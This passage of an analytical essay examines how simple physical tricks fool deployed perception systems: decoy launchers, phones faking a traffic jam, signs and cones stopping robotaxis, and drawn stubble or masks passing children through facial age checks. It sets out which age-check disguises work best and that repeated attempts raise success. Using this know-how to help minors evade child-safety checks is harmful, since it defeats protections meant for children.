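The replica launchers probably fooled Russian personnel rather than software. Drones filmed the replicas and transmitted their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired the missiles. The Telegraph likewise wrote that dummy weapons had duped Russian drone operators. Neither newspaper mentions software that labelled the object as a launcher. The camera accurately showed an object shaped like a HIMARS, and whoever was watching drew the wrong conclusion. The case is good evidence that dummies draw fire, but it does not show that a classifier would have made the same mistake.

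A classifier working from the same video might well have made the same mistake, because the best dummies fool people at close range. An officer in a Ukrainian brigade told the BBC that a visiting commander saw a decoy and asked who had ordered artillery there. A human check is therefore a weaker safeguard against these dummies than against Russia's striped trucks, which a person recognises immediately. A second type of sensor could help, although the Telegraph reported that newer Ukrainian dummies also imitate heat and radar signals.

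Dummies can also backfire. One of their makers told Ukrainska Pravda that careless use leads the enemy to scout more thoroughly instead of firing haphazardly. The extra scouting uses up the enemy's time, but it may also expose real guns nearby.

### A traffic jam without cars

Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the location and speed of people's phones. In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert released a video of himself slowly pulling 99 phones through the city in a handcart. The map showed traffic jams on streets that appear empty in the footage, according to CNN.

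The phones were real and the map showed their movements correctly, but it wrongly treated them as belonging to drivers stuck in traffic. Anyone on the pavement could have seen that there was no jam, whereas a wooden launcher can fool a person standing near it. Weckert deliberately reproduced an error he had noticed at a May Day demonstration, where the map showed a crowd of people on foot as heavy traffic, as he explained in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020).

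Google responded to the stunt with good humour, saying it welcomed inventive uses of Maps, "whether via car or cart or camel". It said Maps could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries, including India, Indonesia and Egypt, but had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon". Google did not announce a specific fix in the statement.

The jam appeared only while the cart was moving, and Weckert often had to go up and down the same street to produce it. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* reports that the street went back to green when a vehicle using Maps drove past normally. Data from one vehicle could thus outweigh data from 99 phones, presumably because real congestion would have slowed that vehicle too, but on an empty street there was no such vehicle to correct the map.

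At first some journalists suspected a hoax. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) quoted a Google Maps engineer who believed the stunt was possible, and Google treated it as real in its reply. Other people later repeated it, once with only 20 phones. The false jam is therefore well supported. Weckert also said the cart had diverted drivers, but nobody published a count of diverted cars, and he kept the date secret to protect the borrowed accounts.

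### Painted aircraft in Iran

On 4 March 2026, in the first week of the US-Israeli war against Iran, the Israeli military posted infrared footage of a strike on what it said was an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. Some viewers thought the target was a painting, because the rotor blades looked the same after the explosion. Others pointed to how the smoke moved, and a note attached to one post said that the heat pattern, including cool shadows, would be almost impossible to fake with paint. The Israeli military did not respond to the debate, according to NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?*.

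A day later a much clearer picture appeared on Telegram. It looked like a satellite photograph of an airfield with two aircraft silhouettes painted on the ground and a bomb crater where a third had been. One Facebook post of the image drew more than 224,000 reactions, according to Islam's *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*. The image appealed to people partly because captions contrasted missiles worth millions of dollars with a little paint.

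The image was AI-made. Summers (2026), in *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict*, reported that it carried an invisible watermark used to identify pictures from Google's image generators. An Agence France-Presse report in the Taipei Times (2026) also noted gibberish coordinates. Manojlović (2026), in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, added that the silhouettes were identical and too large for the buildings beside them, and that a detection program put the probability of AI generation at 99.8 per cent. The watermark is the strongest of these findings. Detection programs can produce false positives, as DW's *Fact check* (2026) warns.

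Exposing the image did not settle whether the helicopter in the Israeli video was a decoy. Manojlović wrote that there was no official confirmation as of 26 March, and no later official finding appears to have settled it. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found no Iranian official who had confirmed that decoys were painted, despite posts claiming otherwise. Independent checking was difficult because many commercial satellite companies had restricted access to their sharpest images during the war.

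US intelligence assessments in April gave some support to the broader claim that Iran was using decoys. Many of the sites that the United States and its allies had struck were believed to contain dummy installations, according to i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, which relied on a New York Times report. The assessments covered Iran's missile forces, not the helicopter. Even if the helicopter were proved to be a painting, it would still be unclear whether an analyst or a program had selected it. An Israeli journalist quoted in NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026) said that Israel had "very likely" used advanced data processing in the war, but no public evidence connects such software to this strike.

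Aerial footage has misled experienced crews before. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, and their gun-camera film seemed to prove it. Months later, a team on the ground confirmed 93 hits but only 26 tanks completely destroyed, and decoys were among the reasons for the gap, according to Just Security. In the Iranian case, wreckage would be the clearest proof of a real helicopter. Independent pictures of the spot from different times of day before the strike could also settle the matter, because a painted shadow would not move with the sun.

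## False signs, pictures and obstacles in front of automated cars

An automated car has to respond to whatever appears on the road ahead, often within a second or two, whereas an air-defence crew can decide not to fire at a doubtful target. Braking for something that is not there usually causes a delay, or at worst a rear-end collision, but failing to stop for a real hazard can kill someone. Developers therefore have good reason to make driverless cars stop on weak evidence, and most of the tricks people have tried on these cars make them stop.

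These tricks are hard to interpret because an onlooker can't tell whether the car's software misread the scene or read it correctly and followed a cautious rule.

### A stop sign on a T-shirt

In 2024 Jason Carr, an e-bike enthusiast who posts videos from Arizona, stepped out from behind parked cars in front of Waymo's driverless Jaguars and revealed a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. The cars stopped, but CarScoops reported that some commenters doubted the shirt was the reason, because a car might stop for anyone who seemed to be stepping into traffic.

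CarExpert reports that the cars stopped in three of four further tests Carr did from the pavement, and that a stopped car drove on when Carr walked away or hid the shirt.

Hiding the shirt is a better check than moving to the pavement. A cautious car may wait for a person at the kerb who looks ready to cross, so the pavement tests do not fully rule out that the cars were yielding to a pedestrian. If Carr covered the sign without moving, only the sign changed, so the sign is the most likely reason the car had been waiting. A stronger test would also have Carr stand at the same spot in a plain shirt while several Waymos went by.

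The night-time results also suggest that the cars were responding to the sign on the shirt. In the dark they stopped in some scenarios but not in others, perhaps because the shirt reflected less light than a real sign, as CarScoops suggested. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which does not need daylight, so a car that was merely yielding to a pedestrian should have stopped about as reliably at night as by day.

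Four tries are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they were independent, three successes would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 20 to 99 per cent. Carr also decided which attempts to publish. The videos are therefore poor evidence of how often the shirt would stop a Waymo, though they are fairly good evidence that it could in 2024.

The OECD's public database of AI incidents also lists the case under the title *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* and classes it as a hazard that has caused no harm. The entry also attributes the stops to a misread sign, but an AI system wrote the text from press coverage, so it is not an independent source.

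### Whether a car should obey a sign that a person holds

Carr suspected that the software had mistaken the shirt for a sign held by a construction worker. CarScoops found this explanation reasonable and thought it made the stops look more sensible. Road workers and school crossing guards hold up stop signs, and a car that ignored them would be dangerous. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by InsideEVs said the company was using machine learning to teach its cars to respond to hand signals and construction signs.

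This is a good defence of the rule, but not of the perception, because most human drivers would see at once that the sign was part of a shirt. If the software classified the scene as a worker holding a stop sign, that error caused the stop, and the shirt was a decoy. If it detected only a stop sign close to a person, and a rule told the car to stop for any such combination, the stop was due more to the cautious rule than to an error. Waymo did not immediately respond to CarScoops, and only someone with access to the company's logs could tell which of these happened.

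A real stop sign held by an impostor is a different problem, because camera images can't show whether a person has the authority to direct traffic. In November 2026 a video on X showed someone in a fluorescent vest walking towards a Waymo with a stop sign. The car backed slowly over a pedestrian crossing, passed a traffic cone and turned away, according to RT en Español's *Descubren el 'mayor miedo' de un coche autónomo* (2026). The evidence is weak because RT is a Russian state outlet that did not verify the clip, and the account that posted it has Tesla's stock symbol in its name. Even if the clip is genuine, the car may have been keeping its distance from the approaching person rather than responding to the sign.

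Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake and ignored people who had authority. In November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recalls came days after California barred the cars from its freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). In one incident, highway patrol officers were holding traffic back by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, and a Waymo tried to drive past them.

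Hogan wrote in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company would fix the problem with a software update, although one of the two recalls still had no fix by the end of the month. Hogan also asked what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. Making a car more willing to obey people in the road would help it respond to real officers, but would also make it easier for impostors to misdirect.

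Developers could reduce the conflict by requiring stronger evidence for an instruction to go than for one to stop. A car that wrongly crosses on red may hit someone, which is worse than the delay from a mistaken stop. Carr's shirt might still delay a taxi under this policy, but a company could reasonably accept that.

### Cones on the hood

In the San Francisco cone protests, the cars probably detected a real object on the hood and followed a cautious rule. Waymo and Cruise have never publicly explained why the cars stopped, but later events provide some evidence.

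Safe Street Rebel, the group behind the protests, campaigns against cars and for cycling, walking and public transport. A reporter from Mission Local (2023) spent the evening of 8 July with four members on bicycles, who stopped a Waymo and two Cruise cars. They tried to pick only empty cars and to avoid bus stops and junctions, but the windows were sometimes too dark to see whether anyone was inside, and a passenger in one Waymo swore at them. The method took no technical skill, though the group included a fair number of tech workers, and members compared the protest to the "original notion of hacking".

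The group timed its campaign to a vote by California's utilities regulator on whether the two companies could carry paying passengers throughout the city. It argued that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The fire department had logged 66 incidents with driverless cars since May 2022, which gave the complaint some official support, but the regulator approved the expansion by three votes to one.

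A Waymo spokesperson called the protest vandalism and said the group's "understanding of how AVs operate" was incorrect. The remark probably referred to the idea that the cars treat a cone as a sign of an emergency, but the spokesperson offered no other explanation. Cruise said obstructing its cars risked congestion, and told Taylor that the protest had little effect on its fleet.

In KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), a car with a cone on its hood flashes its orange side lights and stays where it is. This seems more like a response to a fault or to an object touching the car than to a closed road ahead, since the car might have tried to turn or find a way round a closure.

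Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told the same reporter that developers make such software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be very serious. As a result, a car can fail to drive normally even when it would be safe. Wan had studied open-source driving data, not Waymo's or Cruise's software, so his explanation fits overcautious driving in general better than it fits their cars' reaction to the cone.

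Three years later, some Waymos drove through cones. A passenger, Elliot Slade, said that on Highway 101 in May 2026 his car "went through the cones and then sped up", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Waymo recalled thousands of cars that June after several had passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. These incidents make it less likely that the cars in 2023 stopped because of what a cone means, though Waymo has changed its software since then, and a row of cones at freeway speed is a very different scene.

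*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver has been stopping Waymos since the service opened there in September 2026. He pulls up in front of a Waymo in his Toyota Corolla, sets out cones and throws eggs at the Waymo. The article explains in one place that the software treats cones as no-go zones, and in another that the cones obstruct the cameras. But the Corolla alone may explain the stops, because it is a real obstacle that would stop any driver.

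The Denver cones falsely suggest roadworks, but the software correctly detects cones in the road. Better perception would not remove the car's main weakness, which is that it has no driver. A human driver could move the cones, or take one off the hood, in a few seconds. A driverless taxi has to wait for company staff, who could arrive within about ten minutes in San Francisco, according to the protesters.

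### A speed limit misread by one generation of camera

Many ordinary cars display the speed limit their camera has read, whereas outsiders have to guess what a robotaxi's software reported. Researchers at the security company McAfee used this display to test a camera made by Mobileye, a supplier whose system was in more than 40 million vehicles. After they put a small piece of tape on a 35 mph sign, two Tesla models from 2016 read the limit as 85 mph, according to McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). This is the clearest misperception among the road cases because the error appeared on a screen in front of the driver.

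The tape attack was only partly low-tech, because the team used computation to find it. They first computed sticker patterns to fool their own image classifier, which recognised signs correctly when the stickers were placed at random. The computed stickers also fooled the Teslas. The researchers then removed stickers one at a time to see when the effect would stop, and found that a single piece of tape was still enough. Someone with a roll of tape could have found the same attack by trial and error.

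The error could also reach the car's controls. On Teslas with the relevant features, a driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the speed the camera had read. McAfee filmed a car starting to accelerate towards 85 mph, though the tester braked well before it got there. The trick therefore worked at the system level, but only on an early version of the feature, after the driver double-tapped the lever, and while nobody corrected the speed. McAfee described the work as "highly academic at this time".

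The affected cars used the EyeQ3 chip, part of Tesla's first generation of Autopilot hardware. McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not appear to make the mistake, though McAfee called this testing very limited. By then, new Teslas no longer contained Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read speed signs.

McAfee told both companies about the problem in the autumn of 2019, more than four months before publishing. Neither planned to fix the cars already on the road, though Mobileye said its newer cameras dealt with the problem. Older cars therefore kept the weakness until they were scrapped, whereas a robotaxi company can update its whole fleet.

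Mobileye also argued that automated cars would back up the camera with other technologies and data, such as crowd-sourced maps (Claims Journal, *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test*, 2020). This is a strong reply for permanent signs, since a map that gives the limit as 35 mph is good reason to reject a reading of 85. It is weaker for temporary signs, which may differ from the map because something on the road has changed. Maps don't show a worker's stop sign, so the car cannot dismiss Carr's shirt just because the map shows no stop sign there.

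The robotics researcher Missy Cummings told the same publication that the weakness was not specific to Tesla or Mobileye. She may be right about the general problem, but the 2020 camera's better result suggests a supplier can fix a particular error.

### A wall painted like the road

In March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, put a foam wall across a road, with a picture of the road continuing on it, and drove a Tesla Model Y towards it on Autopilot, a driver-assistance function. The car went through the wall at 40 mph, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*.

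A Lexus with Luminar lidar passed all of Rober's tests. Tangermann reported in an earlier article that the Tesla also hit a mannequin of a child and failed in simulated rain and fog. Rain and fog degrade the camera's image, so those failures did not involve deception. In the wall test, the camera had a clear view of a misleading picture, which hid a real obstacle and also acted as a decoy by showing an open road.

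The cautious-rule explanation does not account for this result, because the car did not stop. Either the software failed to recognise the wall, or it was not in control. InsideEVs listed critics' complaints that Autopilot seemed to be off during parts of the test, that Rober had used several takes, and that Luminar, which sells lidar, had promoted the video. The first complaint is the most serious, because if Autopilot was off, the video shows a person driving into a wall. The use of several takes matters less if the aim is only to show that the failure is possible, but it matters for estimating how often the failure happens.

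PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025) noted that Rober's car was running an older version of Autopilot, which leaves the driver responsible. Tesla's more advanced software, Full Self-Driving, might have behaved differently.

A Tesla owner repeated the test within days. According to CarScoops, the car failed in some runs, as Rober's had, but not in others, apparently because of newer versions of Full Self-Driving. The failures make it less likely that Rober's result came only from a disengaged Autopilot, and the successes suggest that a camera-based car can be trained to stop for such a wall. Showing that the software made the difference would require running the old and new versions on the same car in the same light.

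The comparison with the Lexus does not isolate the effect of lidar either, because the two cars also had different software and brakes. But there is good reason to expect lidar to help, because it measures the distance to a surface, and the picture on the foam does not change that distance.

Lidar would help much less with a false sign. A real stop sign is a flat, painted surface, so the car cannot use distance measurements to decide whether to obey it. This is probably why Carr's shirt could stop Waymos that carried lidar, and why adding sensors works better against false scenery than against false instructions.

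### Film actors on the side of a bus

In early 2026, shortly before Waymo was due to start trials in London, John McDermid described at the city's Science Media Centre how a driverless car had braked in error for actors pictured on a bus, an accidental case rather than a deliberate deception. The story reached the public through The Telegraph and the Daily Mail, and no transcript of the briefing appears to be available. Guessing Headlights quoted McDermid as saying that the difference between an advert and real people seems obvious to a human but is not obvious to an AI.

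The advertisement was for the 2015 film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* Film posters normally go up around the release, so the stop probably happened that year, when driverless cars were still experimental. The story would then be about ten years older than the headlines that connected it with Waymo's London service, and would show little about the cars in that service.

If the account is accurate, the car's perception failed but its braking rule was sound, since a car should brake hard for people standing in its path. But McDermid's quoted remarks do not explain how anyone established the cause. The car might have braked for the bus itself, perhaps because the bus had moved towards its lane. A log showing that the car had labelled the side of the bus "pedestrian" would confirm the perception error.

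DM News reported no injuries. McDermid was concerned that a sudden stop caused by a false alarm could surprise the driver behind. Raising the detection threshold would reduce such stops, but the car might then brake later for a real person stepping out beside a bus. Lidar could ease this tradeoff by helping the car distinguish a flat picture on a bus from a real person.

### How common the tricks are

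Waymo's cars gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. They have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Denver police attribute about 30 eggings over roughly 12 weeks to the man with the Corolla, or about one for every 200,000 Waymo rides nationwide, though the rate in Denver must be much higher. Waymo put its losses at roughly $2,000, and the district attorney's office declined to bring charges.

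The cone protests were also small compared with the fleets, though less so. On its most successful night, Safe Street Rebel stopped about ten cars. Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at a time and Cruise had 300 at night, so the group stopped at most 2.5 per cent of them. It sometimes stopped the same car twice.

These rates are low mostly because few people try the tricks, so they are not evidence that the tricks usually fail. Carr's shirt worked in most of the published attempts. Waymo found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, but crash statistics leave out cars that stop unnecessarily for a man in a T-shirt. A count of unnecessary stops would be more informative, and Waymo could produce one from its logs.

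Human drivers differ from one another, but thousands of Waymos run much the same software, so a trick that works on one Waymo will probably work on many others. A software update can also remove the weakness from all of them. No retest of the stop-sign shirt on Waymo's current software appears to be public, so it is unknown whether Waymo has fixed that weakness.

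## Disguise at age checks and face recognition

Millions of children want to use apps that are supposed to keep them out, whereas few people have a reason to stop a driverless taxi. *Lawmakers say they’re protecting kids* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Australia barred under-16s from social media in December 2025 and that France finalised a ban for under-15s in July 2026. New child-safety rules took effect in the UK in July 2025.

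Online age checks are probably the largest public case of untrained people probing a deployed perception system. A child can try a disguise at home, see the result within seconds and often try again, whereas the crew of a striped truck can judge the stripes only by which trucks return. In a July white paper, Yoti (2025), a British company that sells age checks, counted more than 850 million of them worldwide, though most of those users were presumably not trying to deceive the check.

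### How a camera estimates age

In facial age estimation, a model estimates a user's age from an image of their face, and the software lets them in if the estimate reaches a threshold. It does not need to identify the user. Many products add liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera rather than a photo or a screen. Holding up a picture of an adult and drawing on a beard are both presentation attacks, but liveness detection mainly targets the picture.

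Yoti reports that its facial age estimates are off by an average of 1.1 years for ages 13 to 17 and 1.3 years for ages 6 to 12, so some 12-year-olds will pass a check for 13 without a disguise.

### Most bypasses involved no visual trick

Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026) has the best survey of how children get past the checks. The British non-profit surveyed 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 and their parents between 15 September and 1 October 2025, and weighted the answers to match the UK's children by age, gender, region and deprivation.

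Of the children, 53 per cent said a platform had recently asked them to verify their age, and 32 per cent said they had got round an age restriction by some means in the previous two months. Forty-six per cent said age checks in general were easy to bypass, and 17 per cent said they were difficult to bypass.

The children mostly used methods that did not involve a camera. Thirteen per cent had entered a false birth date, 9 per cent had used someone else's login, 8 per cent someone else's device, 7 per cent a virtual private network (software that hides a user's location) and 6 per cent someone else's ID. Only 3 per cent had used a random photo to pass a facial age check. Seventeen per cent of parents said they had actively helped their child get round a check.

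The AVP Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, argued in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that a false birth date is not a failure of age-checking technology, because a platform that just asks for a date has not installed any. This is correct, so the 32 per cent figure does not measure how often children fool perception systems.

But the 3 per cent figure understates how often children fool cameras, because most of the children had not recently faced one. Of those whom a platform had asked to verify their age, 37 per cent reported a facial check, which is about 20 per cent of the whole sample. If all the children who used a photo were in this group, roughly 15 per cent of those who faced a camera tried to fool it with a picture. This estimate is rough because 3 per cent of the sample is only about 38 children. Some of them may also have uploaded a picture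 file rather than shown a picture to a camera, which would not count as low-tech deception.

### One moustache and no comparison

In February 2026, Internet Matters held seven online focus groups with 23 children and 21 parents. The mother of a 12-year-old boy said she had caught him drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and that "it verified him as 15 years old".

Internet Matters confirmed to the AVP Association that drawn facial hair came up only in the focus groups. The publication's opening summary mentions it alongside the survey's 32 per cent, which could wrongly suggest that the survey counted it. Several focus group participants had heard of it working, but the mother's account is the only published one that includes a result.

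She did not name the product, and nobody reported what age it gave the boy with a clean face, which might have been the same. Another 12-year-old boy told the focus groups that Roblox, a gaming platform, had estimated his age as 15, and he mentioned no disguise. An estimate of 15 would be enough for a service with a minimum age of 13 but not for Australia's limit of 16.

The AVP Association responded that credible liveness detection should stop both a cartoon character and a drawn moustache. This is reasonable for the cartoon character, which is not a live face, but less convincing for the moustache. *YOTI* (2025), a test report on Yoti's product from the Australian government's trial of age checks, describes the facial check as looking for a "single, live face using a genuine input device". A boy who draws a moustache on his lip and uses his phone meets that description, so either the age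 model has to ignore the moustache or another component has to detect that it is drawn.

*Facial Age Estimation* (2025), a research roadmap, lists make-up, hairstyles, facial hair and glasses among the means of presentation attack, but adds that they are very often just lifestyle choices. A component that rejected faces altered in these ways would therefore also reject many honest adults.

### How children find out what works

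Australia's ban gave children an even stronger reason to experiment, because many stood to lose accounts they already had. For *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues (2026) held five focus groups of two to four children between December 2025 and February 2026, just as the ban took effect. They recruited the 15 children, aged 12 to 16, through school newsletters.

The title refers to phone phreaks, hobbyists who from the 1960s explored the telephone network and learned to make free calls by imitating its control tones. The researchers see a similar pattern among the children, who learned how the checks worked by trying things out and passed on what they learned. The children said they also picked up information from conversations at school, social media, online searches and rumour.

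Many had not needed a trick. Some said no platform had checked them, and others lost an account but got it back within days. Given (2026), in *Australia has already banned social media for under 16s*, describes the same uneven enforcement and writes that many of the children whom platforms asked for images reported fooling the system with masks.

Focus group participants mostly described visual tricks that other people had used. A 12-year-old girl said that someone had worn a Santa beard "and that worked". A 13-year-old girl mentioned a friend's red lipstick. A 14-year-old boy said he had passed a scan himself, with the light dimmed, a serious expression and his cheeks sucked in. Because he did all of this at once, it is impossible to tell which change mattered, or whether he would have passed anyway.

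A 16-year-old boy scanned his own face for his little sister's age check. The software may have estimated his age correctly, but it wrongly treated his face as the account holder's, much as Google Maps treated the phones in Weckert's handcart as belonging to drivers.

Rumours are a poor guide to how often a trick works, because children have little reason to retell a failure. If a disguise works in 2 per cent of attempts and 1,000 children try it, about 20 will succeed, and most people will never hear about the other 980. But rumour can be an efficient way to find weaknesses, because nobody has to understand the software and one success is enough for others to start trying the same thing.

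A 15-year-old boy who had learned the trick had also heard that if the software sees any facial hair, "it automatically thinks they're an adult". This explanation is a guess that the software relies on a shortcut feature.

### Why an absurd disguise can work

Nansen and colleagues conclude that a disguise, such as a fake beard, could work even if no person would believe it. One 13-year-old girl had not tried to get past the age check because she knew she "wouldn't 'look the part'". She was judging her appearance as a shop assistant would, but the software may classify it differently.

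A shop assistant would recognise a child in a Santa beard as a child in a costume. An age model has no such category. It returns an age for any face it receives, and it was trained on photographs in which people with beards were almost always adults. In Ukraine, a person could recognise a striped truck at a glance, but an automated age check may have no person watching.

*VPNs, 'Old Man' Masks, and AI* (Lavoipierre, 2025) reports an early test by the University of Melbourne and Princeton that offers some evidence beyond the children's accounts. The researchers tried party-shop masks, false noses, odd expressions and video game characters on three leading age-estimation tools. Most did not work reliably, but after repeated attempts the researchers got something cheap past each tool. Shaanan Cohney of the University of Melbourne, who also co-wrote the focus-group study, said the successes came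 from about "20 minutes of playing around".

Cohney called the results preliminary. He said that he and students had got the tricks to work, but adults are an imperfect stand-in for 12-year-olds. The team also used the vendors' demonstration pages. Iain Corby, head of the AVP Association, said such pages may not have every security control switched on. Cohney replied that the companies provide them to show that their technology has no such weaknesses.

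Corby also said that some providers might spot 97 per cent of attacks and others 98 per cent. These rates are less reassuring if a user can keep trying. If a product misses a share p of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 3 per cent, this is about 9 per cent for three attempts and 46 per cent for 20. Attempts with the same face and mask are not really independent, so the true chance is probably lower for a child who keeps using one mask, though changing the disguise each time may bring it closer to the calculated figure.

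Corby blamed some British platforms for allowing unlimited attempts at the age check, which let people "effectively test and find different ways around it". A limit on attempts would therefore protect a platform even if the age model stayed the same, but the limit has to last. A 12-year-old girl told Internet Matters that whenever she goes live on TikTok, its software detects that she is under 18 and bans her for ten minutes, after which she can go live again.

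### Drawn stubble on seven models

*Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides the missing comparison between a plain face and the same face in disguise. The researchers used a program to draw beard stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick on photographs of children from three public datasets. The drawings are deliberately crude, like something a child could do with a marker or ordinary cosmetics. Each altered picture differs from the original only in the drawing, so any change in the estimated age must come from it.

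The researchers ran the pictures through seven models: three conventional vision models, two models trained on captioned images and then adapted to estimate age, and two general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures. They counted anyone estimated to be 13 or older as having passed, because 13 is a common minimum age for social media. The results therefore do not show children passing as adults.

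Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of children whom a model correctly judges to be under 13 in the original picture but judges to be 13 or over once the drawing is added. The table gives the average over all models and datasets, the highest rate for any one model on one dataset, and the average when an image generator made the alteration look realistic.

| Alteration | Average flip rate | Highest flip rate | Average with realistic alteration |
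|---|---|---|---|
| Beard stubble | 20.8% | 61.4% | 36.3% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 39.5% | 8.8% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 22.4% | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 8.4% | 15.7% |

Stubble raised the estimated age by 2.9 years on average. The crude moustache, the disguise that made the news, had the smallest effect, raising the estimate by only 0.1 years. On two of the datasets, it slightly lowered the estimates of one model, MiVOLO. The study therefore gives only weak support to the mother's story, although a real pencil moustache might work better than the one the program drew.

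Even without any disguise, the models wrongly passed about 12 per cent of the children on average. With stubble, they passed about 29 per cent.

Some children got a lower age estimate with make-up than without it. With eye make-up, the models misjudged 4.8 per cent of the children they had judged correctly without it. The share of all children judged correctly fell by only 1.1 percentage points, because the models also correctly judged some children they had misjudged without make-up. These corrections would not help a platform much, since a child who gets a lower estimate can wash the make-up off and try again.

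Results differed more between models than between most of the disguises. Stubble flipped 42.5 to 61.4 per cent of MiVOLO's correct judgements, depending on the dataset, but only 0.2 to 7.3 per cent for LLaVA-1.6, one of the two general-purpose models. Accuracy on ordinary pictures does not explain the difference. LLaVA and another model, ViT-Age, had similar average errors, 3.2 and 3.3 years, but stubble flipped 10 to 37 per cent of ViT-Age's correct judgements. A buyer who compared only average errors would have rated these two models about equal.

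The effect also varied between groups of children in the one dataset that the researchers broke down this way. Stubble flipped the result for 24.0 per cent of Indian children, 23.7 per cent of Black children, 17.7 per cent of white children and 13.9 per cent of East Asian children. Girls had higher rates than boys for all four alterations, with a clear gap for eye make-up (4.8 against 2.4 per cent) and a negligible one for the moustache (2.0 against 1.9 per cent). The study does not establish why the rates differed, but the same drawing may stand out more on some skin tones than on others.

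### Facial hair as a shortcut

Sarridis and colleagues explain the results through shortcut features. Facial hair is associated with adulthood in the training pictures, so a model can learn to treat it as strong evidence of age. It is better evidence than the metal token in the hospital X-rays, because growing up causes facial hair, but a child can add a fake beard in a minute. A cue can therefore be reliable in photographs of people who have no reason to mislead, yet unreliable at an age gate, where the user wants a particular answer.

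Lipstick fits the same explanation, since young children seldom wear it in photographs. The moustache fits less well. Models that had learned to associate facial hair with age might have responded to a crude moustache too, but they responded much more strongly when it looked real, perhaps because the crude version was too unlike the moustaches in the training pictures. A disguise can work even if it looks absurd to people, but the absurdity does not help, and realism sometimes makes the disguise more effective.

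Stubble may also work partly by covering the smooth skin of the cheeks and chin, which could be a cue for youth. A meaningless drawing of the same size, such as random dots, would have helped to separate the two effects.

To repair the fault, the researchers left each model unchanged and trained a small classifier on the features that the model extracts from a picture, adding some altered pictures of children to the training data. With altered pictures equal to 1 per cent of the children's pictures, the best of five training methods cut MiVOLO's flip rate for stubble to 3.7 per cent. Ordinary training on the same pictures left it at about 34 per cent. The models therefore already extracted enough information to tell most children from older people despite the stubble.

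This is encouraging, but the repaired models were tested only on the four kinds of drawing they had trained on. A child with a different disguise might still get through, just as new stripes might defeat a drone that has learned the old ones. The tests also used only pictures of children, so a classifier that rejected everyone would have scored perfectly. The published results therefore do not show how many teenagers aged 13 or over the repaired models would wrongly turn away.

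Sarridis and colleagues note that nobody wore the disguises and that they tested the models in isolation. A platform may also look at account activity and contacts, which could expose a child who had passed the face check. The researchers call it "an open question" whether the errors would let someone bypass a complete product. The study also did not test the commercial models, which may be more accurate. Together with the children's accounts, it makes it likely that simple disguises sometimes work on deployed age checks, but nobody has published a success rate against one.

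### What became of CV Dazzle

Someone trying to fool an age check wants the software to detect a face but misjudge its age, whereas people avoiding face recognition often try to keep the software from detecting a face at all. The best-known attempt is CV Dazzle, a set of bold hairstyles and make-up designs that the artist Adam Harvey created in 2010 for a master's thesis at New York University. Like the paint on the Russian trucks, it is named after the dazzle camouflage on First World War ships.

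Harvey designed it against the then widely used Viola-Jones detector. This detector slides a window across the image and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, for example to check whether the eyes are darker than the cheeks below them. Each window must pass many stages of such comparisons, and the detector discards it at the first stage it fails. Patches of dark and light in unexpected places could make a face fail, although a person would still see it.

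Harvey writes in *CV Dazzle* that the algorithm the original designs targeted fell out of use in security between about 2013 and 2016. It was replaced by neural networks, which do not depend on the same fixed comparisons. Harvey made new looks in 2020 and presents the project as a strategy rather than a fixed pattern.

Harvey knew which algorithm his 2010 designs had to defeat, but a wearer normally does not know which one a camera runs. People who wear clothing with computed patterns have the same problem. In *HyperFace*, a later project that used a textile pattern to produce false faces, Harvey warns that camouflage should be considered temporary, "especially technical camouflage". Photographs of the 2010 designs still circulate, but someone who copied one today would be conspicuous to people, and the software would probably detect their face too.

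### Disguises from designers who knew nothing about the software

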